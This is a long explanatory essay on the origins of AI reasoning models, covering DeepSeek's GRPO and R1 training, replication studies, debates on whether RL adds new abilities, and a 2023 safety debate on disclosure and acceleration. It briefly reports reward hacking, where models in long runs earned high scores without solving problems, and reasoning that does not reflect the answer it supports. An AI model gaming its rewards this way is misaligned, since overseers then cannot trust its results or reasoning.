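DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after the o1 announcement, but about 17 months after OpenAI got its first convincing results in mid-2023. The ten-week gap shows how soon a competitor could release something similar once everyone knew it was possible, but it doesn't show when DeepSeek began. If DeepSeek started in September 2024, the announcement may have ended a lead that would otherwise have lasted much longer, but if its work was already well advanced, the announcement may have done little more than hurry the release.

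DeepSeek has published no dated account of the project. Its earlier research, though, shows that it did not start from nothing.

### The algorithm DeepSeek already had

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) described DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in February 2024, seven months before the o1 announcement. GRPO needed fewer computing resources than Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm it was based on, which developers commonly used to train language models.

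Both algorithms need to know whether an attempt was better or worse than expected. In PPO, a second model estimates what reward to expect at each point in the text. This second model is usually about as large as the one in training, so it takes a lot of memory. GRPO instead has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer with the others in the group. The result of the comparison is the answer's advantage:

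```
A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)
```

Here *r* is the reward for one answer. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right and earn 1 while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433:

```
Right answer:  (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
Wrong answer:  (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58
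```

Training then makes every token of the two right answers more likely and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages. If only one answer in eight were right, its advantage would rise to about 2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were right or all eight wrong, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them. The questions therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

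Unlike STaR, which trained only on successful attempts, GRPO also learns from the failures.

Two further terms keep the training stable. One limits how far a single update can benefit from changing an answer's probability. The other penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself:

```
ratio = new probability of the answer / old probability of the answer
goal  = min( ratio × A,  clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )  −  β × drift
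```

If ε is 0.2, for instance, a good answer gets no further credit once it has become 20% more likely. Training maximises the average of this objective over all the answers.

Shao and colleagues used GRPO on a model with 7 billion weights that they had already trained on a large amount of mathematical text and on worked solutions. The GRPO training used about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. For each question, the model wrote 64 answers of up to 1,024 tokens, and a learned reward model scored them. This training raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

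So DeepSeek was rewarding chains of thought, and had published its method, well before OpenAI announced o1. But the gain on MATH was only five points, so anyone who read the paper in the spring of 2024 could have taken GRPO for a modest improvement to an existing technique.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

For R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO to a much larger base model. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure:

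1. Start with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, of which it uses 37 billion for each token.
2. Put each question into a short template. The template asks the model to think through the problem first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part.
3. Have the model write 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 answers in all. Each can be up to 32,768 tokens long.
4. Score the answers by fixed rules, giving equal weight to being right and to using the tags properly.
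5. Calculate each answer's advantage within its group of 16, and adjust the model's weights.
6. Repeat with new questions for 10,400 steps. After step 8,200, raise the length limit to 65,536 tokens.

DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. It also decided against learned reward models for reasoning, whether they judged final answers or individual steps, because in long training runs the model being trained tended to find ways to earn high scores without solving the problem.

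R1-Zero's single-answer accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and a vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. The 77.9% figure comes from the revised version of the paper, which corresponds to the article in Nature. The figure in the first version, from January 2025, was 71.0%. DeepSeek did not reward length, but the average answer grew longer throughout training. Both answer length and accuracy jumped when the team raised the length limit.

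The change in behaviour resembled what OpenAI's researchers remember from o1. While working on an equation with nested square roots, a partly trained version of R1-Zero stopped in the middle of the algebra, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and began again from the original equation. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became more common.

DeepSeek called this an "aha moment" for its researchers too. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* reports that Sea AI Lab later tested several base models and found that they sometimes corrected themselves before any reinforcement learning, so the training probably made an existing behavior much more frequent.

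GRPO seems to have mattered less than the rest of the procedure. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO mainly saved memory and tuning effort. A more important difference from DeepSeek's work of the previous February may be that R1-Zero could write at least 32 times as much before answering. It also started from a far larger model.

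### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek took most of the readable examples used to train the finished R1 from R1-Zero's output, keeping answers that were correct and easy to follow. People rewrote some of these in a more conversational style. An earlier DeepSeek model rewrote more in that style, and people checked the results.

Training on these examples made the model's output more readable but made the model worse at mathematics. It scored 59.0% on AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. More reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then trained the model on a mixture of reasoning and ordinary tasks. After a final round of reinforcement learning, it scored 79.8%.

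The extra stages therefore added about two points on AIME, or less than a third of a problem on a 15-problem exam. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 did slightly worse than R1-Zero. The stages helped much more with following instructions and writing answers people prefer. R1 already had most of its mathematical ability after the simplest part of the process, which is also the easiest for others to copy.

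DeepSeek found that putting worked examples in the prompt, the technique that started this line of research, consistently made R1's answers worse. It recommends simply stating the problem.

### What DeepSeek and Moonshot say about o1

The first version of *DeepSeek-R1* reported in its abstract that R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1-1217, a version of o1 from 17 December 2024. The revised abstract does not mention o1, and neither abstract credits OpenAI with the training method.

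DeepSeek is more forthcoming about the 2022 papers. The introduction to the revised version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper credits the work of Wei and Kojima with showing how much intermediate steps help. It then presents reinforcement learning as a way to avoid depending on human-written reasoning, which might limit a model to human methods.

R1-Zero's procedure also owes something to earlier work on chain-of-thought prompting. Its template asks a base model to think before it answers and gives no examples, so it is a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt. DeepSeek could have thought of such an instruction without Kojima's paper, but by 2024 the idea was already in the published literature.

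Moonshot acknowledges OpenAI more directly. *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's 2024 work for the idea of training chains of thought with reinforcement learning. It reports a score of 77.5 on AIME and describes the model as matching o1. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot did not use tree search, a model to estimate future rewards, or rewards for individual steps.

The citation shows that Moonshot knew of OpenAI's announcement, but not whether the company had already begun work. The similarity between the two Chinese methods is more informative because they became public on the same day, so neither team could have copied the other's published recipe. Both companies independently found that the simple approach was enough, which suggests that it was not hard to find for a team that could afford to experiment on a large model.

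Another possible explanation for DeepSeek's speed is distillation. Nine days after R1's release, Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Sacks gave no details. If he was right, DeepSeek gained from access to OpenAI's products as well as from the o1 announcement.

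In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek says it trained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text generated by OpenAI's models. But it says some of the web pages contained many answers from those models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. By late 2024, any developer who collected text from the web would have had the same indirect exposure, which could be a problem or an advantage.

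Distillation probably does not explain most of R1-Zero's improvement. OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought, so DeepSeek could not simply have collected them from users' sessions. R1-Zero's score also rose by 62 points during training that rewarded only its own attempts. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, cited other labs' replications as a reason to think the method works without OpenAI's outputs.

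### After the recipe was public

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and R1-Zero, along with six smaller models that it had made by training Alibaba and Meta models on R1's output. The smaller models had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Anyone could now read complete chains of thought, train other models on them, or try the reinforcement learning themselves.

Outsiders did so within weeks. The Open-Reasoner-Zero project published its code, training questions and model weights, and by 31 March 2025, ten weeks after R1's release, it had expanded its training set to 129,000 questions. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, the project used plain PPO with simple rule-based rewards and dropped the penalty for drifting from a reference model. Two parts of DeepSeek's recipe, GRPO and the penalty, therefore turned out to be optional.

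Alibaba released Qwen 3 on 29 April, 14 weeks after R1. Its largest models went through training stages much like R1's, and users could switch the reasoning on or off. Alibaba had already released a reasoning model, QwQ, before DeepSeek published its recipe, but the recipe may have helped Alibaba build a better one.

The AI researcher Huan Sun told Scientific American that R1 had been "quite influential", and thought it might have affected almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. *Reasoning Models Weren't Born in 2024* argues that R1 did more than o1 to make reasoning models easier for others to build, because outsiders had until then known nothing about how to train one.

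DeepSeek published R1's method too late to explain how the large developers got started on reasoning models. Alibaba, Google and Zhipu had already released theirs, and Moonshot released its own the same day. Anthropic and xAI followed about a month later, and had presumably been working on theirs for some time. The published method made much more difference to universities and smaller groups, which lacked the resources to spend months finding out which parts of it mattered.

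### Should OpenAI have said less?

In June 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon called it "crazy" that the company had described the principles behind o1 when announcing it. Some people replied that the pieces were already public, and others that rivals would have worked them out anyway by using the model.

There is a lot of evidence for the first reply. Nye and colleagues had suggested using reinforcement learning to improve a model's written steps in 2021, Zelikman and colleagues had done something close to it in 2022, and DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024. But if public knowledge had been enough, we would expect some other company to have released a reasoning model before September 2024. None did, although the papers were available to all and the press had written about Q*. Other companies probably lacked confidence that a familiar idea would work extremely well at a large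 scale, and OpenAI's scores and graphs gave them that confidence.

The second reply is right about some of what OpenAI disclosed. Users of o1-preview could see that the model took a long time to answer, developers could see from their bills that it had written thousands of hidden tokens, and the summaries showed that it was reasoning through the problem. Even if OpenAI had released the model without explanation, competitors would have known within a day that a long chain of thought before the answer helped a great deal.

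They would have found it much harder to tell how OpenAI had produced those chains. A model trained on thousands of expert solutions, or one that searched among candidate steps, might have looked the same from outside. Even knowing that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, Lambert favoured a more complicated design than the one that worked for DeepSeek and Moonshot. Without that knowledge, more teams might have spent their first months on search or on buying step labels.

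So roon has a point, but only about the mention of reinforcement learning. Leaving it out could have delayed rivals only by the time they needed to test reinforcement learning against the alternatives. For DeepSeek, which had been training models this way since at least February 2024, the delay would probably have been weeks. OpenAI would have had to keep o1 itself off the market to prevent rivals from learning that reasoning models worked.

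## Why reinforcement learning on reasoning worked in 2024 and not earlier

By 2022 researchers had tried rewarding a model for written steps that led to correct answers, yet no company released a reasoning model until September 2024. More papers on chains of thought could have shortened that gap if developers lacked ideas, but they would have made little direct difference if developers were waiting for better base models or more chips.

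### Eric Jang's explanation

In February 2026 the AI researcher Eric Jang asked why a method as simple as R1-Zero's had not worked earlier. Jang had no inside knowledge of the large laboratories and presented the answer as a guess. It has five parts:

1. The base model had to be strong enough to produce some coherent reasoning before any reinforcement learning. Jang considers this the most important condition, because a weaker model never makes the attempts it needs to learn from.
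2. The training had to be on-policy, meaning that the model learns from attempts by its latest version. STaR had the model go through all the questions before updating its weights.
3. Fixed rules had to decide the reward. This was counterintuitive, since general reasoning would seem to need a general judge.
4. Developers needed enough computing power to generate many long chains of thought with a large model.
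5. They had to be confident enough to reward only the final answer.

Jang compares the last condition to training a model to predict the planets' positions far in the future, scoring only the final prediction, and finding that the model had learned the laws of physics along the way. Researchers who had watched neural networks exploit loopholes in rewards had good reason to expect gibberish instead.

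They were partly right to worry. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding right answers did not ensure that a second model could tell from the reasoning alone which answer it supported. Rewarding right answers did improve accuracy, though.

Papers could have supplied the second and third conditions, which are choices of method, and a striking result could have supplied the fifth. No paper on prompting could have supplied the computing power. It is harder to say whether such a paper could have improved the base model.

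### Earlier attempts with weaker models

Six months before o1, a team mostly at Meta tried much of what Jang describes. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights on GSM8K's written solutions. They then compared several ways of rewarding right answers, including expert iteration, which is the method behind STaR, and PPO, which is on-policy.

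| Training | 7 billion, one answer | 13 billion, one answer | 7 billion, right at least once in 96 | 13 billion, right at least once in 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written solutions only | 41% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Then expert iteration | 48% | 53% | 80% | 88% |
| Then PPO, rewarding only the right answer | 44% | 51% | 77% | 85% |
| Then PPO, rewarded by a learned verifier | 46% | 51% | 79% | 83% |

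The gains were small, and the best method stopped improving after two rounds. On-policy training did slightly worse than expert iteration, and a learned verifier did about as well as a fixed rule, so neither of Jang's conditions on method made much difference with models this weak. The team concluded that the models hardly explored beyond the kinds of solutions they had learned from fine-tuning.

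By March 2024, researchers at a large company had tried rewarding only final answers and had published the disappointing result. That result, like DeepSeek's modest gain from GRPO the month before, gave readers a reason to work on something else. Jang's main lesson is that a method that fails with a weak starting model can succeed with a strong one. If Jang is right, accurate papers about weak models may have slowed some rivals down.

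Similarly, *DeepSeek-R1* reports that reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion weights failed to improve their AIME results, so the team moved to larger ones. But a strong base model need not be large. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists a 7-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi that reached 56.4% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning on its base model. DeepSeek had reached 47.0% with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, which has more than four times as many weights.

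Technique also mattered once the base model was good enough. With the same Qwen2.5-32B, *DAPO* (2025) reported only 30% using plain GRPO, but 50% after several refinements, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. One refinement was to drop questions from which GRPO could learn nothing. The 20-point gain is large, but plain GRPO had already raised the score from near zero.

For a company that could afford the base model, computing power was probably less of an obstacle than it might seem. R1-Zero would have generated about 210 billion tokens during training if every answer had reached the length limit. DeepSeek had pre-trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 70 times as many. Generating a token and then training on it takes more computing than training on existing text, but the reinforcement learning probably still took less computing than the pre-training. DeepSeek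 released that base model only in December 2024, so it probably could not have trained R1-Zero in the same form much earlier, whatever OpenAI had disclosed.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated what makes a base model suitable for reinforcement learning. They gave identical training to two models with about 3 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

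The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting intermediate goals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did, and more often than a Llama model with 70 billion weights, which seldom backtracked.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed these habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when all the example solutions showed the habits but were wrong. Llama scored 30% to 35% when the examples had an empty chain of thought or one full of placeholder tokens, so extra length did not explain the improvement.

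These examples came from the same game as the test, so the researchers also tried more general text. They picked web pages about mathematics that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Llama then matched Qwen after reinforcement learning. The same amount of mathematical text without the habits helped little.

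This result comes from one game and two small models, so it can't establish what OpenAI or DeepSeek needed. But if it holds more widely, ideas were scarcer than Jang's first condition suggests. Those 8.3 million tokens were less than a millionth of DeepSeek's pre-training text, and a laboratory in 2022 could have paid people to write that much if it had known that its model lacked examples of false starts and corrections. OpenAI had instead paid for clean solutions to GSM8K problems, and such solutions usually leave out failed attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly observes that human-written answers often omit explicit checking and reflection.

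### New abilities or better odds

If reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, its success depends heavily on the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this premise in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solved at least once. This measure is called pass@*k*, where *k* is the number of attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually fail on the first but has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

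The following results are for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO on part of Omni-MATH, a set of very hard competition problems, and tested on the rest and on 500 MATH problems:

| Model | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
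| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the score for a single attempt at Omni-MATH but slightly reduced the number of problems the model could solve at all. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The pattern was similar for other models, for programming and for problems with pictures. Six different reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result. Distillation from R1, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve.

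With hundreds of attempts, a model could reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. For 24 of the 25 that the base model solved, they found at least one sound chain of thought. But one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct contains two mistakes that cancel out. In a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items, the base model calculates 1,924 − 805 instead of 2,024 − 905, and both equal 1,119. Earlier in the same solution, it twice rejects equations that make no sense and starts again, which shows a base model correcting itself without any reinforcement learning.

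The result is not universal. In the Meta experiments, reinforcement learning usually raised both the score for one answer and the share of problems solved at least once in 96 attempts. Critics also object to the choice of problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations in invented systems of algebra, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. The models solved combinations they could not solve before. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes all five about 0.24% of the time, and raising each step to 70% increases that to about 17%.

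Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition. Wang and colleagues count a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row. But a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would have about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used for AIME. The two teams could therefore disagree about whether the same model already had the ability.

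A more controlled experiment suggests when each view is right. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems with 2 to 10 operations, so they knew what the models had seen. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning raised the share solved in a single attempt but not the share solved at least once in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly harder problems, with 11 to 14 operations, extended what the models could solve by up to 42 percentage points. It could also carry a skill over to an unfamiliar kind of story if about 1% of the pre-training text had included simple examples of that kind of story, but it failed with 0.1% or none.

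Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to choose between forward and backward reasoning only if earlier training had taught them both. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), after training, a small Qwen model solved 29 GSM8K problems it had missed before. The base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts, though longer training added some genuine improvement. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) attributes the limited gains to the standard method, which gives no reward on problems a model can't yet solve, and argues that training on problems graded by difficulty can overcome this.

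*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a base version of Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems, replacing its next token wherever a version trained with reinforcement learning would have produced a different one. This happened at about 4% of positions and raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2%. As with "Let's think step by step", a small change to the opening brought out ability the model already had. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not reproduce the rest of the gain, so the model also had to learn when to change course.

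Much of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which may be unusual. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, but did little for Llama. Given the first 60% of each MATH problem, this Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the problems from memory, while a Llama model could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that an unsuitable prompt format probably made the base model look worse than it was. Some of the apparent gains from reinforcement learning may therefore come from memory or formatting. This objection applies much less to results on Countdown puzzles and invented algebra.

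On either view, the base model has to succeed sometimes, and some models already did on some problems before 2024. In June 2022, Google's Minerva could solve most MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts, so reinforcement learning might have improved it a lot. It is less certain that Minerva would also have learned to write long, self-correcting chains, since even a 70-billion-parameter Llama from 2024 rarely backtracked.

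### Step-by-step solutions in later training data

The strongest argument that publication mattered is that the prompting papers may have led to better base models. After 2022, developers trained models to write out their steps and then used those models to write training text for the next generation. If that text made base models strong enough for reinforcement learning, the prompting papers helped create the condition that Jang considers most important.

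Alibaba documented this loop for its mathematical models in September 2024, the month of the o1 announcement. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, describe it in enough detail to follow:

1. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a general assistant, extracted questions and answers from mathematical documents and wrote new ones. These went into a corpus of about 700 billion tokens, which also contained web pages, code and exam questions.
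2. Alibaba trained the Qwen2-Math base models on this corpus.
3. It then fine-tuned them on chains of thought. The models wrote several solutions to each problem, and Alibaba kept highly scored ones with the right answer. Where no answer was available, it used a weighted majority vote.
4. The resulting Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct wrote more pre-training text, and the corpus grew to over a trillion tokens.
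5. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5-Math base models on the larger corpus.

Step 3 combines a filter like STaR's with voting, and the report cites Google's January 2022 paper for step-by-step reasoning. The base model from step 5, with 7 billion weights, scored 55.4% on MATH, while the general Qwen2 model with 72 billion weights scored 51.1%. Other researchers then used the 7-billion-weight model to reproduce R1-Zero's method on a small scale, reaching 43.3% on AIME 2024. In this case, the documents link the published techniques to a base model on which reinforcement learning worked.

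The two versions' results don't show how much the model-written solutions contributed, because Alibaba also added web pages and books between the versions and started the second from better general models. It didn't report results without the synthetic text.

*OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested some of these ingredients separately by giving Llama-3.2-3B extra training on different kinds of text before reinforcement learning. Good mathematical web pages helped most, while a lower-quality collection barely helped. Adding short step-by-step solutions, of the kind common after 2022, helped further only if the mixture also contained a little instruction-following text. Long chains of thought helped considerably but made the training unstable. With over 200 billion tokens of extra training, Llama models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

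This weakens the argument, since most of the benefit came from ordinary mathematical text, and the long chains came from a 2025 dataset, too late to have helped o1 or R1. But even where nobody deliberately added worked solutions, a model trained to explain things had helped prepare some of the web text. For the largest collection, the researchers had a Llama assistant grade sample pages for usefulness, trained a filter on the grades, and had a language model rewrite the pages that passed.

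DeepSeek gives a similar but less detailed account of its own base model. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the model's ability to propose plausible solutions to the large amount of mathematics, code and written reasoning in its training data. DeepSeek did not estimate how much of this came from the OpenAI answers in its web pages. The web had contained textbooks, forums and worked exam answers long before 2022.

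The training-data argument fits OpenAI least well. The company got its first convincing results in mid-2023, when its best announced model was GPT-4, and OpenAI has said that the vast majority of GPT-4's pre-training data ended in September 2021. That was before the GSM8K paper and four months before Google's chain-of-thought paper. OpenAI could have added worked solutions later, but its base model can't have gained much from web pages written in response to the prompting papers. The argument therefore better explains how Alibaba, DeepSeek and smaller groups could follow than how OpenAI got there first.

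Even the followers had reasons besides the prompting papers to generate worked solutions. GSM8K's solutions were public in 2021, and companies building assistants had a commercial reason to make them explain their answers. Without Google's paper, developers would probably have started somewhat later, once they saw how much better their models did with worked solutions. That might have delayed the open base models of 2024 by some months, but it would hardly have stopped them from improving, because the web pages, larger training runs and better filtering would have come anyway.

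## The 2023 dispute over whether spreading the technique sped up progress

In February 2023, 19 months before OpenAI announced o1, AI safety researchers were arguing about whether the spread of chain-of-thought prompting had sped up AI progress. The argument began with Conjecture's *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the post that traced the technique to a small group around AI Dungeon. Conjecture wrote that the delay before the discovery became widely known had "drastically slowed down progress", which would imply that making the technique public sped progress up again.

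The post opposed deliberately making AI more capable for the sake of safety research. It tried to rebut two arguments: that such work does little harm if others would soon do it anyway, and that drawing out existing models' abilities early avoids surprises later. Paul Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, had used both to defend his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. He argued that holding back such techniques creates an overhang of abilities that existing models have but nobody has yet drawn out. In his view, people then underestimate AI for longer, and change comes more abruptly when they discover those abilities.

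Conjecture replied that drawing out a hidden ability speeds up AI just as much as discovering a new one, and gave chain-of-thought prompting as its example.

### Conjecture's two routes

Conjecture said that spreading the technique sped up progress directly, because once it was public, AI companies began to fine-tune models on chains of thought, which made the models much more capable. It named PaLM as the main public example. PaLM was only prompted to produce chains of thought, but Flan-PaLM, its fine-tuned successor, fits the description.

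The indirect route was through investment. Models that reasoned in steps impressed outsiders and were more useful to customers, so they attracted attention and money. Conjecture thought this money would compound more if it arrived earlier.

Conjecture answered the objection that somebody else would soon have found the technique anyway by arguing that research is not an efficient market. Few people worked at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little commercial pressure, so an idea that seemed obvious to one researcher might not occur to the others. Two years passed before anyone measured the effect of "Let's think step by step", which supports Conjecture's argument.

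### Christiano's reply

Christiano replied in the comments on LessWrong and disputed nearly every part of the story. In his view, chain-of-thought prompting became popular when models became good enough to use it, and it spread around the time of PaLM because PaLM was large and capable. He doubted that it came from AI Dungeon and said that the labs had already discussed it many times. He also said they had adopted it quickly enough that any delay had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. He thought any effect came almost entirely from postponing the growth in investment.

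He also wrote that, even if Conjecture was right about how the technique spread, he could not see what large improvement had come from fine-tuning models on chains of thought. He said such fine-tuning was not part of ChatGPT, Codex or AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for writing programs. Conjecture answered that outsiders did not know how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT.

Christiano had worked at OpenAI while it was building GPT-3, so he was well placed to know what its staff had discussed. He gave more detail that summer in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, writing that OpenAI had discussed the idea internally before it trained GPT-3 and that users found it independently several times within two months of the model's release. He also pointed to ALBA, a training scheme he had proposed in 2016, in which models would tackle harder problems by reasoning in steps and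 dividing up the work. Robertson's talk of "amplifying" GPT-3 in 2020 probably came from the same line of research.

This account is a recollection, with no internal OpenAI documents to support it, but it fits the public record, since the GSM8K and scratchpad papers both came out before Google's chain-of-thought paper.

Christiano attributed the slow spread to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. This explanation is only partly convincing. Access was certainly limited, but the results of Kojima's team suggest that worked examples already helped the 2020 version of GPT-3 a great deal, and nobody with access published a measurement of that effect.

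### Does a head start grow?

Conjecture illustrated its argument with a graph of two rising curves. One starts slightly higher and reaches the red line for the first "lethal" AI much sooner than the other. According to the caption, a small early increase has large effects later because growth is exponential.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the increase in the graph was not small, since it amounted to a third to a half of the time left before the red line. He asked Conjecture to write down equations and put numbers in them, and argued that if growth is exponential, compounding makes no difference to how much time a discovery saves.

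The calculation is short. Suppose capability *C* doubles every *d* months, and a discovery raises it once by a fraction *g*:

```
C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/d)
months saved = d × log₂(1 + g)
```

With a doubling time of 12 months, a 10% gain saves 12 × log₂(1.1), or about 1.7 months. Later milestones all arrive earlier by that same amount, whether they were two years away or ten. The graph looks alarming because the vertical gap between the two curves keeps widening, but the horizontal gap, which is the time saved, stays the same. Shah said that to find out how much a discovery sped up progress, you only need to estimate how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same gain.

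Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to remind people that effects compound. In its example, a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20% a year to about $12.4 billion after ten years. Shah asked why Conjecture was now measuring progress in dollars, and why the discovery would be worth the same $2 billion if somebody made it ten years later.

The example in fact fits Shah's equation. If total investment is $200 billion and also grows by 20% a year, an extra $2 billion puts it about 20 days ahead of schedule. Ten years later, both the extra sum and the total are about six times as large, so the lead is still about 20 days.

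Other kinds of growth give different answers. One commenter, who agreed that the exponential model did not support Conjecture, suggested that a hyperbolic one might. In hyperbolic growth the doubling time itself shrinks as capability rises, which could happen if AI does more and more of the research on AI:

```
dC/dt = k × C²
time until C becomes infinite = 1 / (k × C)
```

Here a 10% gain in speed shortens the remaining time by 1 − 1/1.1, or 9.1%. This saves more time when the end is further off, so early discoveries matter more.

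A discovery could also raise the growth rate permanently. At the other extreme, progress might follow a trend that depends only on time, so that if one discovery had not been made, another would have taken its place. The table shows how many months a discovery saves in each case. In the hyperbolic row, the milestone is the date when capability would become infinite.

| How progress works | Effect of the discovery | Milestone 2 years away | Milestone 10 years away |
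|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 12 months | 10% gain | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Hyperbolic | 10% gain | 2.2 | 10.9 |
| Exponential, doubling every 12 months | Doubling time falls to 11 months | 2 | 10 |
| Trend that depends only on time | 10% gain | 0 | 0 |

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, had compared some of these possibilities with data and reported the result in the comments under *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. That fits Shah's simple case best, but the work was unpublished and preliminary, and the dataset was small.

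Time horizons have doubled about every 182 days with written reasoning and every 373 days without it. Even if that change in growth rate is permanent, the time saved would keep growing, as in the third row, only if nobody else would have made the discovery. If others would have made it six months later, growth would have sped up six months later, and the delay would be fixed at about three months. It would be shorter than six months because slower progress would have continued in the meantime (6 × (1 − 182/373) ≈ 3.1).

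### How much of the time comes back

Christiano thought that even a fixed saving overstates the effect, because faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He found it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced would bring forward the later stages by only half a year. A more impressive model can get factories to produce chips, people to train in the field, and companies to build products sooner, but not a full year sooner.

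In his summer post he gave the same estimate for improvements to language-model agents, programs that have a model work towards a goal in many steps. Speeding up AI by one day in this way would slow later progress by half a day, though he was sympathetic to anything from nothing to 0.9 of a day. As a check on such estimates, he noted that speeding up everything by a day must bring the future exactly a day closer, so the later slowdown must average zero across all kinds of progress. If cheap, neglected ideas slow later progress, expensive improvements such as better chips must speed it up.

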